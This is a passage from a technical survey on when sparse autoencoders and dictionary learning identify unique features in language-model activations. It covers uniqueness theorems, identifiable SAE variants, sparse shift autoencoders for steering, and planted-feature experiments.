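so $s \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. The spark is at least this large, and codes are unique whenever

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

For the three vectors, $\mu = 1/2$ and the condition allows only one active atom. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) quotes the looser condition $\mu(k-1) < 1$, which would allow two. Two is too many because $a_1 + a_2 = -a_3$, so the same vector can be written with either two atoms or one.

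The condition is very restrictive at realistic sizes. With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the minimum overlap is about 0.019, so the condition can hold for at most 26 active atoms. A learned dictionary will have more overlap, which lowers this limit. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on Gemma 2 2B with 80 latents active, but the Welch bound for a dictionary of that shape implies a limit of at most 36.

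Failing this test doesn't show that codes are ambiguous. The argument assumes the worst case, in which all the overlaps have the largest possible size and line up against one atom. A better test looks at sets of atoms together. The *restricted isometry property*, which Candès and Tao introduced, holds at order $s$ with constant $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Az\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

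for every code $z$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. In words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. If it holds at order $2k$ with $\delta < 1$, the difference between two $k$-sparse codes can't vanish, so codes are unique.

It also limits the effect of noise. If two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within $\varepsilon$, they differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$, or about $2.8\,\varepsilon$ when $\delta = 0.5$.

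Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once $d$ exceeds a constant multiple of $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of atoms. Checking a learned dictionary exhaustively is impractical, because with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 atoms to examine.

### Sparse decoding and linear readouts need different widths

A unique sparse code may still be hard to compute. Basis pursuit is an efficient method that picks, among all codes that reconstruct the activation, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For suitable dictionaries, this is the true code when $d$ is on the order of $k\log(n/k)$. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that no method can lower this requirement on $d$ by more than a constant factor if it must also handle codes that are only approximately sparse.

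A linear readout is much cheaper. It takes the inner product of the activation with a fixed probe vector $b_i$ for each feature, so every other active feature $j$ interferes in proportion to the overlap $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$. If all the interference has the same sign, each overlap can be no larger than about $\varepsilon/k$ for the total error to stay below $\varepsilon$. Overlaps that small need a width that grows with $k^2$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a width on the order of $k^2 \log n$ is enough for features with values between −1 and 1, and that, up to constants, no linear scheme can do better than

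$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k} .$$

The lower bound holds even if the probes point in different directions from the atoms, as long as each probe is nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' atoms. The atoms can overlap heavily, which fits what Costa and Tolooshams found in SAEs whose encoder rows could differ from their atoms.

For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the required widths at about 920 dimensions for sparse recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical hidden width of 4,096 lies between the two. These figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to one, so they illustrate only how the widths scale. The lower bound doesn't strictly apply at these sizes, because its proof requires an error tolerance above 2.2, and even a readout that always returned zero would be off by at most 1.

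Both bounds also cover every combination of active features, including very unlucky ones. If 100 other features are active with random signs, and the overlaps have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, the error is only about 0.16. So a linear readout can work well on most inputs and still fail on some.

This is relevant to SAEs because the encoder of a ReLU SAE is a set of linear readouts, each with a bias and a threshold. TopK SAEs don't quite fit this description because they also compare latents with each other. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to classifying binary features with linear probes, and conclude that a bias and an activation function do not help much. An SAE could therefore have an excellent dictionary and still activate the wrong latents, which would make zeroing a latent unreliable but would not affect adding its atom.

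### When the data determine the atoms

In practice nobody knows $A$. Uniqueness now means that any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every data point using at most $k$ atoms has the same atoms as $A$, up to order and scale.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an early theorem of this kind in 2006. A code's support is the set of its active atoms, so $n$ atoms give $\binom{n}{k}$ possible supports of size $k$. The theorem requires at least $k+1$ samples from every one of these supports, and the samples on each support must span all $k$ of its dimensions. It also places conditions on the competing dictionary and its codes, including the spark condition, which is a weakness because we would like to exclude every competitor.

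Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the conditions on the competing dictionary, so only the true dictionary has to satisfy the spark condition. With $k+1$ codes drawn at random for each support, the data determine the dictionary with probability one. They also constructed a fixed set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes whose data determine any dictionary that satisfies the condition.

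The smallest interesting case shows how the proof works. Take three independent atoms, with two active at a time:

1. Activations that use $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie in a plane. Take four of them, no two on the same line through the origin.
2. A competing dictionary with atoms $b_1, b_2, b_3$ must also build each of the four from two atoms. It has only three pairs to choose from, so at least two of the activations use the same pair. Two activations determine the plane, so the plane of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is also the plane of that pair.
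3. The same argument applies to the plane of $a_1$ and $a_3$, which must belong to a different pair.
4. The two planes cross in a single line, the line of $a_1$. Two different pairs chosen from three atoms share one atom, which lies in both planes and so on this line. That atom is $a_1$ up to scale.

Repeating this for $a_2$ and $a_3$ matches the two dictionaries. For larger $k$, the planes become $k$-dimensional subspaces, and the proof uses induction to reduce the dimension one step at a time.

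The last step shows why variety matters. If $a_1$ only ever occurred together with $a_2$, there would be no second plane to cross the first, and $a_1$ could be any of many directions in it. Garfinkle and Hillar turn this into an exact condition, the singleton intersection property, which says that the supports containing a given atom must have only that atom in common. This takes far fewer supports than all $\binom{n}{k}$. Arrange 100 atoms in a 10-by-10 grid, and let the supports be its rows and columns. Each atom is the only member shared by its row and its column, so 20 supports are enough for $k = 10$. (Their theorem also requires each atom to occur in equally many supports, as here.)

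Their theorem also allows for noise. If a second dictionary reconstructs the noiseless signals to within $\varepsilon$, its atoms match the true ones to within a constant times $\varepsilon$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The second dictionary must have at least as many atoms as the true one and may have somewhat more. In the grid example, a learned dictionary with 110 atoms would still contain at least 90 of the 100 true ones.

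The numbers of samples are less encouraging. For 100 atoms with five active:

| Guarantee | Supports needed | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | 75 million | 452 million |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, with noise | 100 | 30 billion |
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for every dictionary | 75 million | $3 \times 10^{16}$ |

For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, the random version uses about $10^{98}$ samples, more than any dataset will ever contain. That many samples is sufficient but may not be necessary. Based on computer experiments, Hillar and Sommer thought far fewer would probably be enough in practice.

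One experiment also shows that codes can be unique even when the atoms don't look meaningful. Sparse coding of small photographic image patches typically produces atoms that look like short edges. When the experimenters first compressed the patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix, the learned atoms looked like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the edges, as the theory predicts. The experimenters had not chosen the photographs to cover all the required supports.

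Language probably violates the conditions on supports more systematically. Every text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. If a network has a separate feature for each, every support containing "golden retriever" also contains "dog", so the singleton intersection property fails. More text of the same kind doesn't help. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) addresses such hierarchies and the fact that nobody knows the true number of atoms.

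The comparison is between a true dictionary with $M$ atoms, at most $K$ of them active on any input, and dictionaries of other sizes. It assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with richly varied values, and that dictionaries satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property. The restricted isometry condition excludes near-duplicate atoms, and therefore also the dictionary that fills the space densely. Under these assumptions, no dictionary, however large, can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active atoms, and a smaller exact dictionary must use at least $2K$ atoms on some inputs. Merging "French" and "food" to make the dictionary slightly smaller would therefore at least double the maximum number of active atoms, if the dictionary is to remain exact.

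A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to be exact, which is presumably the usual case. If such a dictionary, with $K$ atoms active, comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss, it approximately recovers the atoms that are most prevalent in the training data. This theorem requires inputs on which each feature of a pair is active without the other. A third theorem relaxes that requirement for hierarchies and predicts that a large enough dictionary will contain both the parent and the child feature.

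If language models satisfy these assumptions, a dictionary trained on general text should contain common features such as "written in French" long before it contains rare ones. But the assumption that every combination occurs is very strong, and exact linearity with a fixed $K$ is an idealisation. Peng and colleagues say that their uniqueness theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist, and that its strength could count as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

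### Whether sparse autoencoders meet the conditions

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this theory to SAEs. It calls an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same atoms and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. This is a weaker property than recovering the true features, which the paper does not examine.

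They first prove that agreement on the atoms does not guarantee agreement on the codes. For $k = 2$, their construction has one atom along each axis of a plane and two more atoms in the same plane, each tilted slightly away from one of the axes. Any activation in the plane is a combination of the first pair and also of the second, so two SAEs with this dictionary could reconstruct every activation identically while activating different latents.

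The theorem shows that such a dictionary exists, but it would be a strange one, because for $k = 40$ all of its atoms would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure codes separately from atoms, but it isn't evidence that trained SAEs have this defect.

Wang and colleagues report that, according to Song and colleagues (2025), a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error has a spark above $2k$. Zero error on the *data* can't guarantee this, because the dictionary just described can reconstruct its data perfectly and has a spark of at most 3. For the result to hold, the encoder would have to recover every possible $k$-sparse code, including combinations that never occur in the data.

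Nelson and colleagues then prove a positive theorem with a weaker form of restricted isometry. Instead of all sets of $2k$ atoms, they consider only the sets that arise by combining the supports of two observed activations. Two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes if both satisfy the following:

- The near-isometry holds on all these combined supports with some $\delta < 1$.
- For every atom, some two observed supports have only that atom in common, and no two atoms always occur together.
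- The codes on each support vary in all $k$ dimensions.
- The reconstruction error is small on every activation.

The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error approaches zero. Formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, revealed that the original third condition was too weak. The repaired proof uses a stronger one.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. For $k = 40$ and activations of length one, the proof requires an error below about 0.007, even if the active atoms are orthogonal. Their most accurate language-model SAE has a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38, more than 50 times the limit. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for any SAE they trained on real activations. It may still show which properties matter, and they tested this by making three changes to a standard TopK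 SAE.

The first change lets latents take negative values. An ordinary SAE has to use two opposite atoms for a feature that can point either way, which makes the coherence almost 1. Their replacement, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. The second change adds a training penalty on overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. For the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest values before selection, it is

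$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in S,\, j \ne i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 ,$$

the total squared overlap of an atom with the others in the set, averaged over the set. They call an SAE with both changes an iSAE. The third change replaces the one-pass encoder with five rounds, each of which corrects the code from the round before (iSAE-ME).

They trained each version several times from different random starts, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents. The data were activations from the language model Pythia-160M, activations from the image model DINOv2, and synthetic vectors built from 4,096 known random directions. All have 768 dimensions. To compare two runs, they matched the atoms by cosine similarity. They then divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either, which gives the code overlap below:

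| Version | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: $R$ | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: code overlap | DINOv2: code overlap | Synthetic: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.113 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.487 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.487 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.997 |

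With the full set of changes, the squared error on synthetic data falls to 0.001 and nearly all active latents agree. The proof requires an error several times smaller, so its requirement is conservative. Part of the improvement over TopK comes from the choice of synthetic data, whose features take both signs. A TopK dictionary would need 8,192 atoms to represent these features, but the one tested had 4,096.

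The results on Pythia fit the theory much less well. Allowing negative values raised the code overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, or from roughly 23 to 31 shared latents out of 40. Adding the overlap penalty then lowered it to 0.526, and the better encoder lowered it to 0.375, slightly below the TopK baseline. Yet iSAE-ME has a smaller reconstruction error than TopK and less overlap among its atoms, so under the theorem's conditions it should be more stable. On DINOv2 the penalty helped, but the better encoder hurt there too.

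The penalty seems to have improved the dictionary in one respect, even though the iSAE's own encoder became less consistent. Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method that adds one atom at a time to reduce the remaining error. On Pythia, the iSAE's atoms gave more consistent codes with this method than AbsTopK's did, with a code overlap of 0.472 compared with 0.398.

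A dictionary can have a low $R$ and still have a large $\delta$, because $R$ is an average, whereas the theorem depends on the worst combination of the active atoms. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would have an $R$ of about 0.10, so the penalty brought the Pythia dictionary from 0.183 to nearly the level of random directions. But for 80 such directions, random-matrix theory predicts that some combinations of atoms are about a third shorter than their codes and others about a third longer. The longer ones put $\delta$ at around 0.75 ($1.32^2 - 1$). Errors in the code are largest along the combinations that shrink.

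The guarantee also covers only the data distribution on which both SAEs were trained. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their SAEs recover true features, or that the codes stay consistent on other inputs. This is a serious restriction for steering, because steering can produce unusual combinations of features.

Nelson and colleagues tested some edits on Pythia, using the benchmark SAEBench. One test zeroes latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK scored highest at 0.381, followed by iSAE at 0.348, AbsTopK at 0.330 and iSAE-ME at 0.293. Another test measures whether zeroing the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unaffected. AbsTopK scored lowest at 0.031, and the other three scored 0.043 or 0.044. AbsTopK had the most stable atoms and codes, so greater stability did not bring better edits in these tests. They note that the first test may favour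 TopK, because zero means "absent" more clearly when latents can't be negative.

They suspect that the remaining instability on real activations comes mainly from optimisation, although the dictionaries may also be too small. Uniqueness theorems can't settle this, because they describe which dictionaries fit the data, not whether training will find one. A guarantee for SAEs requires further assumptions. Shi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025) for a proof that one SAE variant recovers the features if the activations follow a particular generative model, and Cui and colleagues (2025) for an analysis in which the best solutions of the SAE objective recover them only under stringent sparsity. Experimenters can't check such results on a language model, because there is no list of its true features, but they can check them on activations they generate from known features.

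## From identified directions to edits that change one concept

The classical uniqueness theorems concern atoms and codes, not the effect of adding an atom to an activation. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) is a sparse autoencoder that learns from differences between activations instead of single activations. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces it and proves that, under certain conditions on the data, each of its atoms is a steering vector for exactly one concept.

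### Pairs that differ in several unknown ways

The training data are pairs of texts that can differ in several concepts at once, and nobody needs to know which ones. Joshi and colleagues suggest social media posts and their replies as pairs that are easy to collect. The pairs that Panickssery and colleagues built, by contrast, differ only in the answer letter.

Assume again that an activation is a weighted sum of true feature directions. If $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the activations for the two texts, every feature with the same value in both cancels from the difference:

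$$\delta = \tilde{x} - x = \sum_{i \in V} s_i\, w_i = W_V\, s .$$

Here $s_i$ is the change in feature $i$, and $V$ is the set of features that change in at least one pair. A layer may encode far more features than it has dimensions, but the unchanged features cancel, so $W_V$ has columns only for those that change. If there are few enough of these, their directions can be linearly independent, and each difference then has only one possible code. The theorem therefore holds without the spark or isometry conditions, even if the directions overlap heavily.

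The SSAE has one latent per varying feature. Its encoder $r$ and decoder $q$ are just matrices with offsets. There is no ReLU, so latents can be negative, as they have to be when a pair goes from French to English. Training aims to solve

$$\min_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta))\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta)\rVert_0 \le \beta ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries of the code. The theorem sets $\beta$ to the true average number of features that change per pair, which nobody knows for real text. A count also has no useful gradient, so the actual training limits the average absolute value of the latents instead. To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of a decoder column to the activation.

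### Why mixing makes the code less sparse

The first result leaves out the sparsity constraint. It assumes that the directions in $W_V$ are linearly independent and that the observed changes $s$ span all of their dimensions. Every autoencoder with zero error then has a decoder matrix $Q$ and codes of the form

$$Q = W_V L, \qquad r(\delta) = L^{-1}s ,$$

for some invertible matrix $L$. This is *linear identifiability*. It isn't enough for steering, because adding column $k$ shifts the activation by $\sum_j L_{jk}\,w_j$, which may change every varying concept at once.

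The second result adds the constraint and a further condition on how the features change. $L$ can then only reorder and rescale the columns, which is called identifiability *up to order and scale*. Each column is therefore a multiple of a single $w_i$, and adding it to an activation gives the activation the model would have computed if one concept alone had been different. The experimenter still has to try each column on some text to learn which concept it changes, in which direction and how strongly.

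The French and food features show what the constraint does. Let the mixed dictionary have the atoms $w_A + w_B$ and $w_B$, where $w_A$ stands for French and $w_B$ for food:

| Change within the pair | True code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| French by $a$ | $(a,\ 0)$ | $(a,\ -a)$ |
| Food by $b$ | $(0,\ b)$ | $(0,\ b)$ |
| French by $a$ and food by $b$ | $(a,\ b)$ | $(a,\ b-a)$ |

If the three kinds of pair are equally common, the true code has 4/3 nonzero entries on average and the mixed code has 5/3. Setting $\beta = 4/3$ excludes the mixture.

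The counting argument extends to any number of features. When $L$ is invertible, each latent can be matched with a different feature that it responds to. If the sizes of the changes vary continuously, exact cancellations have probability zero, so each latent is nonzero whenever its matched feature changes. A latent that also responds to a second feature is nonzero on pairs that change only the second, so if such pairs exist, mixing raises the average number of nonzero latents.

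This result depends on the continuity assumption. If $a$ and $b$ were always exactly 1, the mixed code in the last row would be $(1, 0)$, and the two dictionaries would tie at 4/3. If, in addition, more pairs changed both features than changed only French, the *mixed* dictionary would give the sparser code. Lists of translated words come close to this fixed-size case, since a switch from English to French is probably about the same size for every word.

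### Concepts that always change together

The other part of the condition is *support variability*. For any two varying features, some pairs must change the first without the second, and some the second without the first. This is equivalent to Garfinkle and Hillar's singleton intersection property, applied to changes instead of activations. Each pair can change several features at once. With three features, for example, pairs that always change two of them are enough, provided that all three combinations occur.

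Now suppose that every pair consists of an English legal letter and a French recipe. Both features change every time, so the true code always has two nonzero entries. A code with two latents cannot have more than two, so the constraint excludes no codes. The column that should represent French could be $w_A + 0.6\,w_B$ or $w_A - 3\,w_B$, and training does not favor $w_A$ over either.

If the experimenter adds pairs that change only food, the food atom must be a multiple of $w_B$, because any other choice would give those pairs codes with two nonzero entries. But the French atom can still be $w_A + t\,w_B$ for any $t$, since the code $(a,\ b - ta)$ is no less sparse than $(a, b)$. To determine $t$, the experimenter also needs pairs that change the language but not the topic.

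Joshi and colleagues take most of their proof from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which used it to learn separate variables from many prediction tasks. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without support variability, some groups of features would stay mixed while the rest would still separate, as in the food example.

Differences between paired activations can satisfy the condition when single activations can't. Every text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, which was a problem for the classical theorems. But if one text in a pair is about a poodle and the other is about a golden retriever, the "dog" feature cancels in the difference, and "golden retriever" changes without it.

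### How well the vectors recur and steer

The main experiments used activations from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the last token of each text. Most of the datasets are lists of 100 to 200 word pairs. One dataset has phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe" that differ in up to three attributes. Another pairs a wrong answer with the correct one for each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong.

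The score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches the latents of two models so that their correlations are as high as possible and then averages the absolute correlations. Since nobody knows the true features of Llama, Joshi and colleagues computed it between training runs with different random starts. The baseline is the same autoencoder without the sparsity constraint. In a harder version, they multiplied all activations by a dense invertible matrix before training:

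| Pairs differ in | Varying concepts | SSAE | No constraint | SSAE, extra mixing | No constraint, extra mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English or French | 1 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| Gender | 1 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Language, gender or both | 2 | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.990 | 0.796 |
| English–French or English–German | 2 | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.630 |
| Shape, colour, object | 135 | 0.906 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.546 |
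| Truthfulness | 1 | 0.952 | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.751 |

The constraint clearly makes the runs agree more, but this is weaker support for the theorem than it looks. Three of the six datasets have only one varying concept, so $L$ is a single number and there is nothing to unmix. The experimenters also chose the learning rate and sparsity level partly for high agreement between runs, which is close to what the score measures.

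The dataset with 135 concepts is the most demanding, and it violates the theorem's assumptions. Each attribute has ten values, and each pair of values counts as a concept, which gives $3 \times 45 = 135$. But going from purple to red and then from red to blue is the same as going from purple to blue. If colours have fixed directions, the 45 colour contrasts span at most nine dimensions, and all 135 contrasts span at most 27, so they can't be linearly independent. An agreement of 0.906 is still impressive, but the relevant theorem would be one about overcomplete dictionaries.

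Synthetic data give a cleaner test because the true concepts are known, so the MCC can measure how closely the learned code matches them. With ten varying concepts and up to seven changing per pair, the SSAE scored 0.993 and the unconstrained version scored 0.769. The synthetic data satisfy the theorem's conditions on how features change, so this result is mainly evidence that training can find the solution the theorem describes.

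Joshi and colleagues tested steering on held-out pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. They added a learned vector to the activation of one text and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the activation of the other. Decoders with a higher MCC tended to come closer to the target. To test distribution shift, they applied an English-to-French vector learned from household objects to words for professions, where it also did better than the baselines. This shift in topic is fairly mild, and cosine similarity can't distinguish a vector that falls short of the target from one that also changes other concepts.

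In practice, nobody knows how many concepts vary. When the SSAE had more latents than concepts, its MCC between runs on the four smaller word-list datasets fell from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but its vectors had higher cosine similarities with their targets. Agreement between runs is therefore not a reliable proxy for steering quality, even within this method.

### Comparisons with ordinary SAEs and supervised vectors

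The advantage over ordinary SAEs is less consistent. On activations from a Pythia model, the SSAE had a higher MCC than all four SAEs on seven of eight datasets. But on the four word lists it beat the best SAE, PythiaSAE, by only about 0.01, while the SSAE's scores had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07. The lead was wider on TruthfulQA (0.695 against 0.663 for the best SAE). On sycophancy the SSAE scored 0.430, below all four SAEs (0.435 to 0.493).

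A linear probe trained with labels did better on every dataset that wasn't a word list:

| Dataset | SSAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.695 | 0.714 |
| Refusal | 0.478 | 0.567 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and professions) | 0.792 | 0.946 |
| Sycophancy | 0.430 | 0.983 |

These MCC scores don't measure changes in generated text, but they are evidence against the claim that the SSAE finds more reliable directions than supervision does when labels are available.

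If pairs differ in only one concept, their mean difference is the average change times $w_i$, which is already the right direction, so the theory doesn't predict that the SSAE will improve on it. The SSAE's theoretical advantage is that it can get the same direction from pairs that differ in several concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues had a similar reason for training their small SAE on differences between biomedical and general activations.

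### What the theorem covers

The number of varying concepts can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the theorem can't justify an overcomplete dictionary of everything a layer represents. The theorem is also poorly suited to the data that is easiest to collect. Joshi and colleagues propose that even randomly paired snippets could serve, but two random texts differ in many ways, and over a large dataset $V$ could grow to include most of what the model encodes. Keeping $V$ small requires choosing pairs that differ in only a few ways, which is a mild form of supervision.

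Both results also assume that the layer encodes concepts linearly and that the autoencoder reaches zero error. The measured error was near zero, so the second assumption is much less of a problem than it was for the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers the activation but not the model's behaviour. It guarantees that the edited activation equals the one for a text in which a single concept changed, but later layers receive only the vector, with no record of which concept that was. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, where $h = f_1 - f_2$, adding 1 to $h$ is the correct edit both for raising the first feature by 1 and for lowering the second by 1. When a layer has more features than dimensions, an edit meant to change one concept can always be described as other changes to the features too.

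Later layers might also respond in the same way to a pure atom and a mixture. Venkatesh and Kurapath's null-space argument concerns what can be inferred from a model's outputs, whereas the SSAE learns from activations, so the argument doesn't contradict the theorem. But it also applies to the SSAE's vectors, so a more accurate direction may produce the same text as a less accurate one.

Most of the SSAE experiments can't address this, since they compare activations at the final layer, where almost no computation remains. There are some samples of text generated with a gender vector trained on Bias in Bios and added at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Given the start of a sentence about a physicist working late in the laboratory, the model wrote about a man in all three samples without the vector and about a woman in all three with the vector at strength 2.

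At strength 5 the same prompt gave stranger results. One continuation had the physicist working late to "sheathe the sun in silence", and then called the physicist "he". Another began with the Japanese word for "she". Probably the vector raised the scores of tokens meaning "she", and the model extended the English token to "sheathe" because the grammar required a verb. If so, at this depth the vector affects the next word at least as much as the character's gender. A few samples can't establish how common this effect is, but a high cosine similarity would not have revealed it.

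### Why separate variables might transfer

Separating the variables does not in itself improve prediction. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that an unregularised linear predictor gives the same outputs on mixed features as on separate ones, because its weights can undo the mixing by $L$. In their simulations, separate features helped when only 5% of them mattered, the predictor had a sparsity penalty and there were few training samples. With more samples, all the methods performed about equally well. Separation does matter for an edit to a single latent, because the edit has no weights that could undo the mixing.

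In the recipe example, the correct atom carried over to legal letters and the mixture didn't. Researchers in causal representation learning, who try to recover the causal variables behind raw data, have spent longer considering whether real distribution shifts are this simple.

Their main idea is the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis. As *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states it, small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal mechanisms that generate the data. The example is a set of weather stations in Austria and another in Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so one can write the joint distribution as

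$$P(A, T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A) .$$

The two countries have different altitudes, which changes $P(A)$, but the physics in $P(T \mid A)$ stays nearly the same. The reverse factorisation, $P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$, is equally valid mathematically, but both of its factors change. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that after a shift, a causal model needs to adapt only the affected parts, whereas a non-causal model needs refitting as a whole.

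Moving from recipe sites to legal letters is a shift of this kind, because it changes how often French texts mention food but not what makes them French. If the hypothesis holds, related texts would tend to differ in only a few underlying variables, which makes the SSAE's training assumption more plausible.

But the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis applies only to small changes, and going from multiple-choice questions to open conversation may alter many mechanisms at once. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) notes that learning under arbitrary changes is impossible, so some restriction is necessary, but this one may not hold for text. The hypothesis also concerns the causal variables of the process that generates the data, whereas a network may encode whatever helps it predict the next token, such as the fact that "December"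 and "Christmas" occur together.

Having the right variables is also not enough. Both factorisations of the weather data use altitude and temperature, but only one is stable. An SSAE can at best recover the variables, but not the causal relations between them.

Early work gave limited direct evidence that causal structure helps with transfer. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) found that a model with the correct causal direction adapted faster to sparse changes, but only with two variables and an encoder with a single adjustable parameter. The result also relied on the assumption that the changes are sparse under the correct structure.

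## Experiments with planted features: what trained autoencoders recover

In a planted-feature experiment, researchers choose the feature directions, generate artificial activations as weighted sums of those directions, and train a dictionary on those activations. They can then compare the atoms with the true directions and the codes with the true weights, which they can't do with a language model.

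The usual score for an atom is its cosine similarity with a true direction, and a common threshold for recovery is 0.90. Edits made with an atom that meets this threshold can still be imprecise. A unit-length atom with a cosine of 0.90 has a component of length 0.44 orthogonal to the true direction, so raising the target feature by 1 also moves the activation by 0.48 in that orthogonal direction.

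### Familiar features in a new combination

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used planted features to test how methods handle a distribution shift. In each activation, a few features are active with values between 0 and 1, and a random matrix mixes them into fewer dimensions than there are features. Feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during testing. Each method turns the activations into codes, from which a classifier predicts whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5.

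The smallest version has three features in a plane. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, with the first vector twice as long as the others, and the training data contain only the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. A linear classifier on the activations can be perfect on these data by reading along the direction at right angles to feature 2, which amounts to the rule

$$2f_1 - f_3 > 1 .$$

Features 1 and 3 never occur together in training, so the $f_3$ term does no harm there. When they do occur together, the rule requires $f_1 > 0.5 + 0.5 f_3$ and misses half the cases it should catch. Sparse decoding avoids this problem because an activation built from features 1 and 3 lies in the wedge between their directions, and no other pair of features can build it with positive weights.

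An SAE's encoder is *amortised*, meaning that training fixes one map from activations to codes, which the SAE applies to every input. The alternative is to solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with FISTA, a standard algorithm that holds the dictionary fixed and minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the code. FISTA starts from an all-zero code and repeats two steps a hundred times or more: it adjusts all the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them all towards zero. The combinations of features that occurred in training affect its code only through the dictionary. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using the one-pass encoder instead of optimising each code separately.

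The experiment kept ten features active and varied the total number of features from 50 to 10,000. FISTA with the true dictionary (the oracle) classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size, so the activations contain the information needed to classify them. DL-FISTA, which learns a dictionary by alternating between FISTA and updates to the atoms, reached 92% at sizes up to 500, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

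More training data did not make the SAEs as accurate as DL-FISTA. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's mean correlation with the true values (the MCC of the previous section) rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU SAEs fell below 0.1.

A more powerful encoder did not help with new combinations either. In the three-feature example, adding a hidden layer of 256 units made the codes almost perfect on pairs that had occurred in training, but on the new pair the encoder activated latents for those training pairs. Zeroing or clamping latents on such inputs would edit the wrong features.

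### Swapping the encoder and the dictionary

A bad code can come from the encoder or from the atoms. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this barely changed the MCC, which was roughly 0.15 to 0.4 with either method. Starting FISTA from the SAE's own code made no difference. DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, scored about 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. The SAE's atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. FISTA works well with the true dictionary and badly with the SAE's, so the SAE's dictionary alone is enough to cause poor recovery.

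For editing, this is worse than a fault in the encoder, which would have spared addition. Wrong atoms spoil addition, clamping and zeroing alike.

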